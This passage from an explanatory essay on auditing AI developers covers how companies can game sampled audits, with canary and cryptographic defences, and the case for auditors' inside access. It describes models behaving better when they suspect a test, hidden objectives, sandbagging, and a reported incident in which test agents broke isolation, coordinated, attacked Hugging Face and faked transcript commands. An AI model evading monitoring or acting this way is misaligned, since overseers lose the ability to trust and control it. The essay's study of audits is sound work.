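Meta did something similar with Japanese regulators in 2024. Reuters reported the episode on 31 December 2025 from internal Meta documents, and Carrier Management (2025) also ran the story. The regulators were upset about scam ads on Facebook and Instagram, and Meta feared they would force it to verify the identity of every advertiser. It estimated that this would cost about $2 billion and could reduce its revenue by up to 4.8%. Meta also knew that the regulators were judging its performance by running keyword searches in its Ad Library, a public database of the ads on its platforms.

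Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan searched for to find scam ads. They ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. Within a few months they were finding fewer than 100 such ads in a week, and none in the last four days. According to the documents, the aim was to make problem ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists". A prominent legislator praised the improvement, and Japan did not impose the rule.

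Meta later compiled keyword lists for other countries to mimic what regulators there might search for. It also changed the library so that each new search triggered another round of enforcement on the ads it returned. Searching could then alter what regulators found, much as an auditor's question to a model starts the process that produces the answer.

Meta denies that this was misleading. Its spokesman Andy Stone said the company removes these ads from its platforms as well as from the library, and that fewer scam ads in the library means fewer on the platforms. The deletions must have protected some users. But the regulators were using a few searches to judge all the ads, and those searches were no longer representative once Meta had cleaned up their results in particular. Whatever the trend in Japan, the wider problem remains large. In December 2026 the European Commission said its investigation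 had found "millions" of deceptive ads on Facebook and Instagram, according to CNA's *EU says Meta failing to protect Facebook, Instagram users from scam ads* (2026).

The Japanese regulators might have done better with a random sample from the full list of ads, because Meta could not have anticipated it so easily. An AI auditor can also choose requests at random, but this protects the audit only if the answers already exist when the auditor chooses. The other real cases that Garcia Bourrée and colleagues cite also involve Meta. In one, scientists found inconsistencies in data Meta had shared with them. In another, critics found that Facebook's recommendation algorithm had behaved differently before and during a study. These cases show that companies can have the motive and the means to mislead outsiders, but none of them involves a language model, so they don't show how common this is in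 AI.

### How few answers have to change

Most of the theory is about fairness audits of classifiers, programs that make yes-or-no decisions such as whether to approve a loan. Auditors usually measure the demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups in the share of people who get a yes. A failure rate is simpler because it is a single average rather than a difference between two. Much of the theory applies to failure rates with small changes, but some of the proposed defenses apply less well.

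*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many answers a company must change to pass a fairness audit that it ought to fail. Changing one decision moves the rate for that person's group by one divided by the number of people in the group. To hide a gap that exceeds the audit's limit by g, the company must therefore change at least g × n_min answers, where n_min is the size of the smaller group in the sample. With 400 people split evenly between two groups, each change moves the gap by half a percentage point, so two changes hide an excess of one point. If the smaller group had 40 people, one change would be enough.

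Each changed answer moves the measured failure rate by 1/n, where n is the size of the whole sample. In a sample of 400, lowering the rate from 2% to a limit of 1% takes four changes. A risk-limiting audit requires a sample failure rate well below the limit, so the developer in the earlier example had to repair nearly all its failures, which were still only about 2% of the answers. An audit ten times as large would require ten times as many changes but the same share of answers, which would be little extra work for a developer that has automated the process.

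### What a company can change afterwards

A company could also answer the audit honestly and then alter its model. Yan and Zhang introduced a standard for this problem, called manipulation-proofness, in *Active Fairness Auditing* (2022). The auditor assumes the altered model will still give the same answers, since the auditor could repeat a question and catch a contradiction. The audit is manipulation-proof if every model that agrees with those answers has nearly the same gap. Otherwise, the company could pass the audit with one model and deploy another with a very different gap.

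Choosing questions carefully can help an auditor test simple models, but Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) proved in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* that it can't help against a model flexible enough to produce any combination of answers. Such a model's answer about one person reveals nothing about its answer for anyone else, so only the number of questions matters. Before an audit, the gap can lie anywhere from −1 to +1, a range of width 2. Afterward, the remaining range has width 2 − (a + b), where a and b are the shares of the two groups that the auditor has checked. If the auditor checks 10% of each group, the remaining width is 1.8. No strategy beats a uniform random sample that takes the same proportions from each group.

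Against a very flexible model, an outside auditor can do no better than random sampling, but even random sampling is a weak check. In the 2024 study's experiments on three datasets, with audits covering 10% of the records, more flexible models left more room for manipulation. On the two datasets where flexible models could fit almost any labels, the range left for manipulation was close to its maximum of 2. On the largest dataset, simple linear models left very little.

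*Fairness Auditing* (Verma, Manisha and Gujar, 2026) gives a lower limit on how much a company can widen the gap between two groups after an audit of B people. The limit is (N − B)/s_max, or zero if that is negative, where N is the number of people whose outcomes the company could reverse to widen the gap and s_max is the size of the larger group.

Suppose 10,000 loan applicants fall into two groups of 5,000, with approval rates of 60% and 50%. To widen the ten-point gap, the company could approve the 2,000 people it rejected in the first group and reject the 2,500 it approved in the second, so N is 4,500. If the auditor checks 400 people, all from those 4,500, the company can still widen the gap by (4,500 − 400)/5,000, or 82 points. A random sample of 400 would include only about 180 of the 4,500, so the company could widen the gap by about 86 points.

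The bound describes what the audit alone rules out. It assumes a company that wants the widest possible gap and can build any model it likes, but no lender would want to approve everyone in one group and reject nearly everyone in the other. When Verma and colleagues searched for the most biased logistic regressions and neural networks that agreed with the audited answers, the increases were consistently smaller than the bound. Auditing the people closest to a model's decision boundary also worked better than auditing at random. This is consistent with the 2024 theorem because these models could not fit every possible combination of answers.

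The same reasoning limits claims about a failure rate even more strictly. If an auditor checks 1,000 requests from a list of a million and the developer promises only to repeat those 1,000 answers, the system could in principle fail on the other 999,000. For a model that accepts any text, no such list exists. An audit therefore supports a claim about later behavior only if the developer keeps running the same system, and checking whether it has swapped the model requires separate evidence.

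### Canaries

An auditor can plant canaries among the requests. These are requests whose honest answer the auditor already knows, so a changed answer gives the developer away. Godinot and colleagues estimate the chance of catching at least one change as

1 − (1 − qm/n)^k

where the audit has n requests, the company changes m answers, and the auditor has planted k canaries. The factor q is the probability that a canary looks like any other request to the company. If the company can spot the canaries, q is zero and so is the chance of detection.

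With two changes in 400 answers, 20 canaries and q equal to 1, the chance of detection is 1 − 0.995^20, or about 9.5%. If q is 0.8, it falls to 7.7%. Reaching 95% would take about 600 canaries, more than the 400 answers in the whole audit. In the failure-rate example, the developer changes more answers, seven in 373, so the chance of detection with 20 canaries is higher, at about 31%.

In an audit of failure rates, though, a canary can expose a dishonest developer only if the model's honest answer is a failure, because the developer has no reason to change an answer that already passes. Crowdsourced labels, which Godinot and colleagues suggest as one source of known answers, show what a good answer would look like, so a developer that replaces a bad answer with a good one will match them.

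The auditor would instead need requests on which ordinary users are known to get bad answers. A few of these could be very effective, because a developer that repairs every failure in the audit would have to repair them too. But at a true failure rate of 2%, the auditor would have to send about 1,000 ordinary requests to find 20. A language model's answers to the same request also vary. If a request produces a bad answer on a third of attempts, a good answer during the audit could be chance, so the auditor would need requests that fail almost every time or a statistical comparison over many repetitions.

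### Hiding which answers the auditor reads

Godinot and colleagues' main proposal uses cryptography to hide the sample from the company. It has three steps:

1. The auditor and the company agree on a large candidate set of requests.
2. The company runs its model on all of them, stores the answers in a table and sends the auditor a cryptographic digest, which commits it to that table.
3. The auditor secretly picks a random sample and looks up only those answers.

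The lookup uses private information retrieval, a method of fetching an entry from a database without revealing which entry it is. The auditor encrypts a list that has a 1 at the position of the wanted entry and 0s everywhere else. The company multiplies its table by this encrypted list, which it can't read, and returns a result that only the auditor can decrypt. The auditor can use the digest to check that the company has not altered the table in the meantime.

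This requires modest computation and traffic. With a 128 KiB table, enough for about a million yes-or-no answers, one lookup took about a millisecond and used 8 KiB of traffic. With an 8 GiB table, it took 3.6 seconds and used 2.4 MiB. These timings leave out the one-time setup, and written answers need far more space than yes-or-no answers. The developer also has to run its model on the whole candidate set, but a few thousand extra requests add little work for a developer that already handles millions.

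#### How much harder cheating becomes

A company that doesn't know which answers the auditor will read has to improve the whole table. It also needs a safety margin, since the sample might happen to look worse than the table. According to the paper's main theorem, the company can pass with probability 1 − δ if it changes

(g + √(2 ln(4/δ)/n_min)) × N_min

answers, where g is again the excess gap and N_min is the size of the smaller group in the candidate set. Suppose the auditor samples 400 people from 2,000, with equal groups in both sets, and the company wants a 95% chance of hiding a one-point excess. The square root comes to about 0.21, so the theorem gives about 220 changes, or 11% of the table. Twenty perfectly disguised canaries would then catch the company about 90% of the time, compared with 9.5% when it knows the sample.

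That comparison overstates the method's advantage, because the theorem gives a number of changes that is enough to pass, but fewer may suffice. If about half of each group gets a yes, a normal approximation puts the necessary safety margin near seven points instead of 21. The company would then need about 84 changes, and the canaries would expose it about 58% of the time. A company would need no margin if it accepted a 50% chance of failing an audit that it could previously have passed for certain. It could then make ten changes, the same 0.5% of answers as before, and the chance that a canary exposes it would return to about 9.5%.

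The paper applies its formulas to seven combinations of dataset and protected attribute, using models trained on credit-card defaults, criminal records (the COMPAS dataset) and hate speech on Twitter (HateDay). In each, the company wants to hide half of its gap. Four of the results are below, with 50 canaries and q set to 0.8.

| Dataset and attribute | Answers changed, known sample | Answers changed, hidden sample | Detection, known sample | Detection, hidden sample |
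|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 39 of 1,389 | 156 of 2,778 | 67.9% | 90.0% |
| COMPAS, gender | 20 of 1,389 | 79 of 2,778 | 44.0% | 68.4% |
| Credit-card default, gender | 38 of 6,750 | 152 of 13,500 | 20.2% | 36.4% |
| HateDay, language | 7 of 18,225 | 26 of 36,450 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The detection rates are predictions from the canary formula, not counts of companies caught in a simulation. Hiding the sample roughly doubled the share of answers changed in all seven settings because the theorem's safety margin was larger than the allowed gap. This made the target impossible to reach, so the authors counted the changes needed to remove the gap entirely, which takes about twice as many changes as removing half of it. The HateDay result remains poor because the gap was under one percentage point and the smaller group made up only 8% of the records.

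The advantage is smaller still for failure rates. A developer with a 2% failure rate would have about 40 bad answers in a table of 2,000, and repairing 36 of them would reduce the rate to 0.2%. It would then have changed 1.8% of the answers, about the same share as in a sample it knew about, so 20 canaries would still catch it only about 30% of the time.

The commitment in the second step may matter more than the secrecy. Sending the digest fixes the developer's answers before the draw, which restores one property of paper ballots. But the developer still knows when it writes the answers that the whole table is for an audit. Godinot and colleagues acknowledge this and say that passing may not mean much outside the candidate set if that set isn't representative. They describe a stronger alternative in which the developer runs a committed model on encrypted requests and never sees the questions.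 They consider this impractical for now, because computing on encrypted data is slow and often requires changes to the model.

### Private knowledge about the right answers

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues have the auditor collect a private dataset with known correct answers instead of hiding the sample. A company that fakes fairness has to give some people the wrong decision, so its answers should be less accurate than an honest model's. If the error rate on the private dataset exceeds a threshold, the auditor flags the company as dishonest.

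The dataset has to stay private. If the company knows what the auditor expects, it can look for answers that are fair and close enough to those expectations. The paper proves that such answers exist whenever at least one model the auditor would find plausible is fair.

Even with private data, the test can fail to catch a dishonest company. The chance of detection depends on how large the gap between the groups is in the auditor's own correct answers, compared with the error threshold. If there is no gap, a company can make its answers fair while staying within what the auditor considers plausible, and the chance of detection is zero. If the gap is as large as the threshold allows, detection is certain. Between those extremes, the auditor can calculate the chance in advance, but only by assuming that all plausible models are equally likely.

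The experiments used census data on employment in Minnesota and photographs of celebrities. To fake fairness, the researchers adapted four standard methods for making a model fairer and applied them only to the auditor's questions. This could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points. They then gave the auditor between 100 and 5,000 labeled examples. In one of the four cases, where the model predicted whether a person was smiling, the unfairness that could escape detection fell toward zero as the sample grew. Predicting smiles is easy, so honest models make few errors and the auditor can set a strict threshold. In the other three cases, some unfairness remained hidden however many examples the auditor had.

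This defense doesn't transfer well to failure rates. Faking fairness makes a classifier less accurate, which is how the auditor catches the company. But a developer that replaces a harmful answer with a safe one, or a wrong answer with a right one, makes its answers match the auditor's private answer key more closely, so its model just looks very good. To become suspicious, an auditor would need to know how often comparable models fail, or how often this one fails when its developer doesn't know that anyone is checking.

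### Requests from ordinary accounts

The simplest way for an auditor to learn how a model behaves for ordinary customers is to send the requests as one. If the developer can't distinguish the auditor from everyone else, it can improve the auditor's answers only by improving everyone's, so the sampling guarantee also applies to the answers ordinary customers get.

*IMMACULATE* (2026) is a framework for checking whether a provider runs the model it advertises. The auditor poses as a normal user and sends random queries. The framework assumes that a dishonest provider misbehaves on at least 10% of queries, which is reasonable if the provider is cutting costs by serving a cheaper model to many customers. But a developer that gives special treatment only to an auditor's 1,000 requests among millions misbehaves on far fewer than 10% of queries.

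*AgentProv* (2026) identifies models by how they use software tools, but its discussion of cheating providers applies more widely. A provider that recognizes a test question and has stored the genuine model's expected response can replay it undetected. It can't prepare for questions it hasn't seen, so it has to answer those with the model it is really running. Fresh questions are therefore much safer than a published benchmark, but they don't protect the audit if the developer recognizes the account that sends them, because it could still handle that account's requests with more care.

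An auditor could also use ordinary accounts to check an official audit. Suppose 1,000 requests through the declared channel produce two failures, and 1,000 similar requests from ordinary accounts produce 20. If the true failure rates were equal, a gap this large would occur by chance in far fewer than one in 1,000 audits. The comparison could reveal differences that canaries would probably miss, and the auditor wouldn't need to know any answers beforehand.

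Ordinary accounts are the best of these defenses for a claim about a public product, but the auditor can never be certain that the developer hasn't noticed them. A general sample of everyday questions shouldn't attract attention, but an auditor who is checking how a model handles harmful requests has to send many of them, and few ordinary customers do that. The accounts may trigger even an honest developer's normal controls against abuse. Many claims also cover products that an outsider can't sign up for, such as versions for large corporate customers.

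### When the model recognizes the test

A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently, even if its developer never intended it to. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. It could bias the developer's own tests as well as an outsider's, so an honest auditor might confirm a false figure that an honest developer published.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real conversations and coding sessions, and asked each model which kind it was reading. They scored the models by AUROC, which is roughly the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real transcript. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The newest model in each of the three companies' model families scored highest.

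These scores measure what models can do when asked, but not how often a model considers the question unprompted or acts on the answer. Models' written reasoning provides some evidence of how often they consider it. Li and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 20% of cases early in its training and 80% later. Anthropic writes in its 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model voices such suspicions at a rate "significantly higher than in prior models".

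A model can also suspect that it is being tested without writing this down. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of findings from Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model's internal activity showed signs of such suspicion in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioral tests. The model's clearest written remarks about being tested came mainly in extreme scenarios, such as one where it learns that a dangerous AI has stolen it, and in scenarios designed to suggest a test.

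A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters to an auditor because it can affect the model's behavior. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which strengthening or suppressing the internal signals associated with this suspicion changed models' safety-related behavior. A model may behave better because it thinks someone is watching, or worse because it thinks nothing in a simulation has real consequences.

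When a model behaves better on requests it recognizes as tests, the largest possible error is easy to calculate. If the true failure rate is f, and the model recognizes a share r of the auditor's requests and never fails on those, the auditor will measure a failure rate of f × (1 − r). With r at 29%, a model that fails on 1.4% of real requests would appear to fail on just under 1%. With r at 80%, so would a model that fails on 4.9%. These are worst cases, since a model that suspects a test will still fail sometimes.

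Models also suspect that real conversations are tests. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, six models judged real coding sessions, and about half of their verdicts were "test". If suspicion improves behavior, it also improves behavior in some real conversations, so the audit is biased only to the extent that the model suspects the auditor more often than it suspects ordinary users.

None of the defenses against a dishonest developer corrects the bias that arises when a model suspects it is being tested. Sending requests from an ordinary account doesn't help, because the model responds to the text, and an artificial-sounding question looks just as artificial from any account. A canary gets the same answer inside the audit as outside it, so comparing the two answers doesn't reveal the bias. Hiding the sample doesn't help either, because the sample comes from a table that the model filled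 in while it suspected a test. The auditor has to make the requests harder to tell from real ones, most directly by drawing them from real conversations.

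## The case for giving auditors access inside the company

Developers keep real conversations on their own servers, along with the model's weights, internal test results and records of which system answered which request. An outsider who sends requests and reads answers sees none of this. Supporters of inside access therefore think auditors should not rely mainly on outside sampling, and should be able to examine the company's systems, read its records and question its staff.

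Much later work answers or extends the argument in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024). Until then, as far as the public knew, outside audits of the most advanced models had relied on black-box access and a few documents. Some companies preferred this. When Google lobbied the European Union in 2021, it claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than reading its source code, such as checking its inputs and outputs.

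### Levels of access

An auditor might get any of six things:

1. Answers only. The auditor sends requests and reads the replies, which is black-box access.
2. Token probabilities. The auditor also sees how likely the model rated each word fragment it could have written next.
3. Internal activations. These are the numbers the model computes between receiving a request and producing an answer.
4. Weights. These are the numbers the model learned in training, which determine how it responds to every request. An auditor with full access to them can also retrain the model.
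5. Logs. These include the usage log and records of training and testing.
6. Documents and staff. These include internal test reports, safety policies, records of decisions, and interviews with the people who made them.

Casper and colleagues call partial access to a model's internals "grey-box" and full access "white-box". Access to logs, documents and staff roughly fits what they call "outside-the-box" access. More of one kind doesn't replace another. An auditor could count failures in the usage log without knowing anything about the weights, which don't show what users ask the model.

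The time auditors have for testing also matters. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between access to the model, information about it and the time allowed for testing. It defines three access levels, from black-box access with minimal information (AL1) to white-box access with comprehensive information (AL3). The paper notes that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, both outside testers, had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

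### Why outside testing might not be enough

A language model accepts far more requests than anyone could send, so a black-box auditor has to guess which ones matter. Casper and colleagues point out that black-box tests are unreliable at finding jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around a model's safeguards, and backdoors, which are hidden triggers for bad behavior. They write that a finite number of queries can't guarantee anything about a black-box system "without additional assumptions".

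The sequential test can offer a guarantee after a few hundred answers, but the guarantee covers only an average and assumes random draws and unaltered answers. A model that passes a 1% audit could still give dangerous instructions every time someone types a particular, rarely used phrase. Casper and colleagues mostly want to know whether such a phrase exists, and random sampling is a poor way to look for it. Part of the disagreement over sampling is about which claims people need to check.

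An auditor with the model's weights can search inputs more efficiently than a black-box tester, because they can calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output instead of having to try each variation. They can also fine-tune the model (train it briefly on new examples) to see whether a harmful ability that the developer suppressed comes back.

Activations might even provide evidence that a problem is absent. Suppose an auditor worries that a model panders to users' political views. An auditor who sees only the model's answers can only collect examples in which it didn't pander. Stronger evidence would be that no classifier could predict from the activations whether a user had claimed to be liberal or conservative, because the model would then have nothing to base the pandering on. But the auditor would know only that the classifiers they tried had failed. Casper and colleagues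 acknowledge that these methods are imperfect and that nobody yet knows how to analyze a large model thoroughly.

Casper et al.'s *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) concludes that auditors should disclose what access they had, and that audits meant to provide more scrutiny should use more access. Cen and Alur's *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is closer to this position than the titles suggest, because it treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and asks when an auditor needs more.

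Evaluation reports often omit the disclosure that Casper and colleagues ask for. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 reports by developers and outside testers from 2023 to 2025, on a scale of zero to two for each item. The reports averaged 0.35 for describing the evaluators' access and resources, and 0.15 for explaining how the evaluators were chosen and paid.

### Four levels of assurance

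In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that auditors should examine whole companies. They warn that an audit can be right about the model it tested and still mislead people about the company, which may run riskier models internally or change the system prompt the next week. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence to place in an audit's conclusions.

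| Level | Time and access | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; answers and token probabilities from several versions, some documents | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
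| AAL-2, moderate | Months; some internals, samples of logs, safety documents, interviews | The company's capability tests can be reproduced, and it followed its release rule | Problems outside the sampled areas; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Years; full internals of all models, authority to examine anything | The company did no undisclosed training above an agreed size | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
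| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to evade them | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The paper's cost figures are loose estimates. Some of its authors work for organizations that evaluate AI models, so they have an interest in demand for audits. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It describes AAL-3 as very difficult at best and AAL-4 as infeasible as of January 2026.

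The higher levels, which are designed to deal with deception, weren't ready, and this weakens the case for access as an answer to dishonest developers. According to the paper, auditors at the two lower levels can catch mistakes but are less likely to catch fraud. A company willing to give a sampling auditor special answers could probably also hide documents from an AAL-2 auditor.

Sampling still has a role in this scheme. At AAL-2, auditors rerun a sample of the company's internal tests to check that it conducted them as described, and they must assume the sampled areas are representative. For the highest levels, Brundage and colleagues suggest sampling log entries at random to detect selective disclosure. They also want auditors to draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, much as Stark's election method counts a missing ballot against the reported winner.

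For published failure rates, the main benefit of inside access may be that it allows a comparison audit. An auditor with Anthropic's stored test answers and grades could regrade a random sample of the answers. When the margin is narrow, this requires far fewer answers than a polling audit.

### How much access adds

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tried to measure what an auditor gains from each of these resources. For three audit tasks, they trained a probe, a small neural network that does the auditor's job. They varied how far into the audited model the probe could access, how many queries it received, and how many adjustable parameters it had. The number of parameters represented the auditor's computing power.

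| | Fairness gap | Altered answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question for the auditor | How far apart are the average predictions for two groups? | Did the developer report the answer to this query or to another one? | Is this reply a lie? |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B, Qwen 72B |
| Number of queries | Between 4 and 100 for each gap estimated | From one up to 1,400 for each model | From 100 up to 3,000 for each model |
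| Probe parameters | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |
| What helped most | Queries and compute | Access | Access to one internal layer |

In the fairness task, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 for probes with at least 10,000 parameters. Larger probes reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. Seeing further into the model reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. Goyal and colleagues explain that the fairness gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs already contain the information the auditor needs. A failure rate is also an average of outputs, so the same reasoning should apply. But the experiment didn't test rare failures, and 100 queries would be far too few to check a claimed failure rate of 1%.

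Partial access can still save queries in some audits of averages, as Pitsiorlas and colleagues found when they used a classifier's raw scores.

#### Detecting altered answers

In the second task, a dishonest developer reports the model's response to a different input. The researchers chose that input to flip the prediction while keeping its apparent confidence about the same. Probes given only predictions had an AUROC of about 0.50, no better than guessing, regardless of their size or the number of queries. On average, access to the raw score added 0.08, the layer nearest the output another 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input 0.05, for an average AUROC of about 0.69. That is still well short of reliable detection, though the average includes audits with a single query and very small probes. More queries helped little beyond about 100 per model.

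This experiment is the best evidence that access matters more than sampling when a developer cheats, but it covers only one way of cheating. The developer in the experiment copies activations from another input, so the activations don't match the auditor's query. If a developer instead ran a more careful model just for the auditor, the activations would match, because that model would have processed the query. To detect the switch, the auditor would need evidence about which model ordinary users get.

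#### Detecting lies

The third task used real language models and a dataset of replies labeled as honest or lies. Access to the layer nearest the output raised the AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. The AUROC from the reply text alone was 0.78 for Mistral and 0.91 for Gemma, so an access rule based on one model could be wrong for another.

The probes did much worse on kinds of lies that weren't in their training data. With full access and the maximum number of examples, the AUROC averaged 0.99 on the kind used in training and 0.67 on new kinds. For some new kinds, more access lowered the AUROC, possibly because the probes had learned details specific to the lies they were trained on.

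#### Trading one resource for another

Goyal and colleagues draw curves that connect combinations of access, queries and compute with the same audit quality. Where a curve slopes, an auditor can make up for less of one resource with more of another. If a company refuses to reveal activations, for example, the auditor could ask for more queries.

That looks like a reasonable trade in the fairness task. When answers are altered, extra queries do not help an auditor who sees only predictions. Lie detection falls between these two cases. Without access to internal layers, 3,000 examples gave an AUROC of 0.90, slightly below the 0.92 that probes reached with 100 examples and one layer. With 3,000 examples and one layer, the AUROC was 0.98.

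The exchange rates shouldn't guide real audits yet. The classifiers in the first two tasks took five input values and learned from synthetic data, so they were very different from a commercial chatbot. Goyal and colleagues also trained each probe on more than 1,000 similar models whose true gaps or altered answers they knew, whereas a real auditor usually has one model and lacks this information. A better-designed probe might do more with the same resources, and the researchers say their curves don't represent all audits. The broad difference between estimating an average and detecting a substitution probably still applies to larger models, because it depends on what information the outputs contain.

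### Finding hidden behavior

Some claims about models, such as the claim that a model has no hidden objective, aren't about rates. Goyal and colleagues cite an auditing game by Marks and others, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), in which a team with the model's weights and training data discovered a hidden objective and a team with only API access did not. The result supports deeper access, but because the successful team had both the weights and the training data, we can't tell which made the difference.

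A larger experiment gives less support to white-box methods. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses described the behavior.

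With ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools, all black-box, raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%. They used a second model to write many varied prompts, then had the target continue a piece of text, complete an answer that the tool had started, or write the user's next message. Tools that used activations did worse. On one group of models that was easier to audit, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, but one technique meant to steer models toward honesty lowered the overall rate to 22.3%.

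Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce useful evidence without improving the investigation, because the agent often underused the tool or failed to distinguish that evidence from noise. A more skilled auditor might therefore learn more from the activations. The best black-box tools also used functions that an ordinary chat window doesn't offer, so an outsider might still need the developer's cooperation. Even with direct access to internals, auditors in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) judged only one of five models correctly, and two of five once they could retrain the models.

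### Trade secrets and privacy

Companies worry that auditors will leak valuable information, and even modest access can reveal some. According to Charnock and colleagues, an evaluator might be able to work out a model's size and parts of its design from token probabilities. An auditor who works with several companies could also accidentally carry knowledge from one to another.

Casper and colleagues reply that other industries already manage this risk. A company can run the auditor's programs on its own servers, so that the auditor gets results but can't copy the weights. It can have auditors work on its premises, as nuclear inspectors do, in a secure room, and bind them with confidentiality agreements and conflict-of-interest rules. They add that a company's own employees may be a greater risk, since AI developers regularly recruit from one another.

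These arrangements take staff time, and Charnock and colleagues suggest standard terms and a dedicated contact person to reduce the burden on the company. Some of the technology is also immature. Brundage and colleagues describe a trial in which Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute used secure hardware to protect both sides' secrets during an evaluation, but the trial involved only small systems that weren't in commercial use.

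User privacy is harder to protect, because the people in the usage log haven't signed an agreement with the auditor. Brundage and colleagues suggest having an AI summarize or analyze material that is too sensitive to share. The auditor would then have to trust the summaries, which is awkward if the developer runs the model that writes them. Random sampling helps protect privacy, since an auditor who reads 620 conversations intrudes on far fewer people than one who searches the whole log.

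### Dependence on the company

An auditor who works inside a company may come to depend on it. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, with access comparable to that of the companies' own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. Krywko's Scientific American article *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports several objections. The law professor Lilian Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, expects embedded auditors to befriend the staff and find it harder to criticize them.

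Under the proposal, Anthropic could redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information, but could not redact findings merely because they were unfavorable. Edwards still expects decisions about redaction to be political and commercial. Chiodo thinks documents are of little use without people to explain them, and that an auditor who receives a million documents is no better off than one who receives none.

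#### The Hugging Face investigation

An investigation at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 shows what inside access can look like. In July, OpenAI was testing AI agents on hacking tasks. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated began communicating on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what happened and the terms on which outsiders could examine it.

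Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They had seven agreed questions, including one added at OpenAI's request. The scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the origin of the behavior in training, the earlier message boards that agents had used since May, and the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The researchers couldn't query the main model involved or retrieve data directly, though OpenAI supplied more data when they asked. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the work.

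They still learned a great deal. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, and nine of its researchers answered their questions. No outside sample of ChatGPT's answers could have uncovered these events, because they happened in an internal test and mainly involved a model that OpenAI never released. The report states that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted.

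The investigators used random sampling to check whether their records were complete. They drew 100 messages from the board, looked for the action behind each one in the transcripts, and estimated that agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. A sample of 100 can't establish completeness very precisely. At the 5% risk limit used for the 1% claim, up to about 3% of the board's messages could have come from agents outside the dataset even if the investigators had traced all 100.

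The records were also open to tampering, like those of a paperless voting machine. The agents had found ways to make a transcript show one command while they ran another, and at least 96 transcripts contained such fakes. The investigators found only small, obvious fakes but couldn't rule out more convincing ones. They also had too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that was used for about 5% of the agents in the attack.

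METR took no payment, although it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. The investigators write that they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions and praise OpenAI for its openness. But an auditor who needs the company's goodwill to return has a reason to soften its criticism, even if nobody asks it to.

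Six days is less than even AAL-1 envisages. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR says a full investigation could take weeks or months. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company also brought in outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. One reader, commenting on the LessWrong post of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and called for the kind of access and editorial independence given to the US agency that investigates plane crashes.

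### Matching access to claims

Jacob Steinhardt, who leads the nonprofit AI lab Transluce, told Krywko that randomly sampling interactions doesn't help people anticipate new problems. That is a good reason to want other kinds of audit as well. But a random sample can check claims about past or current behavior, such as a developer's statement that a safeguard triggers in fewer than 5% of sessions.

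The minimums below are an original synthesis, not a published standard.

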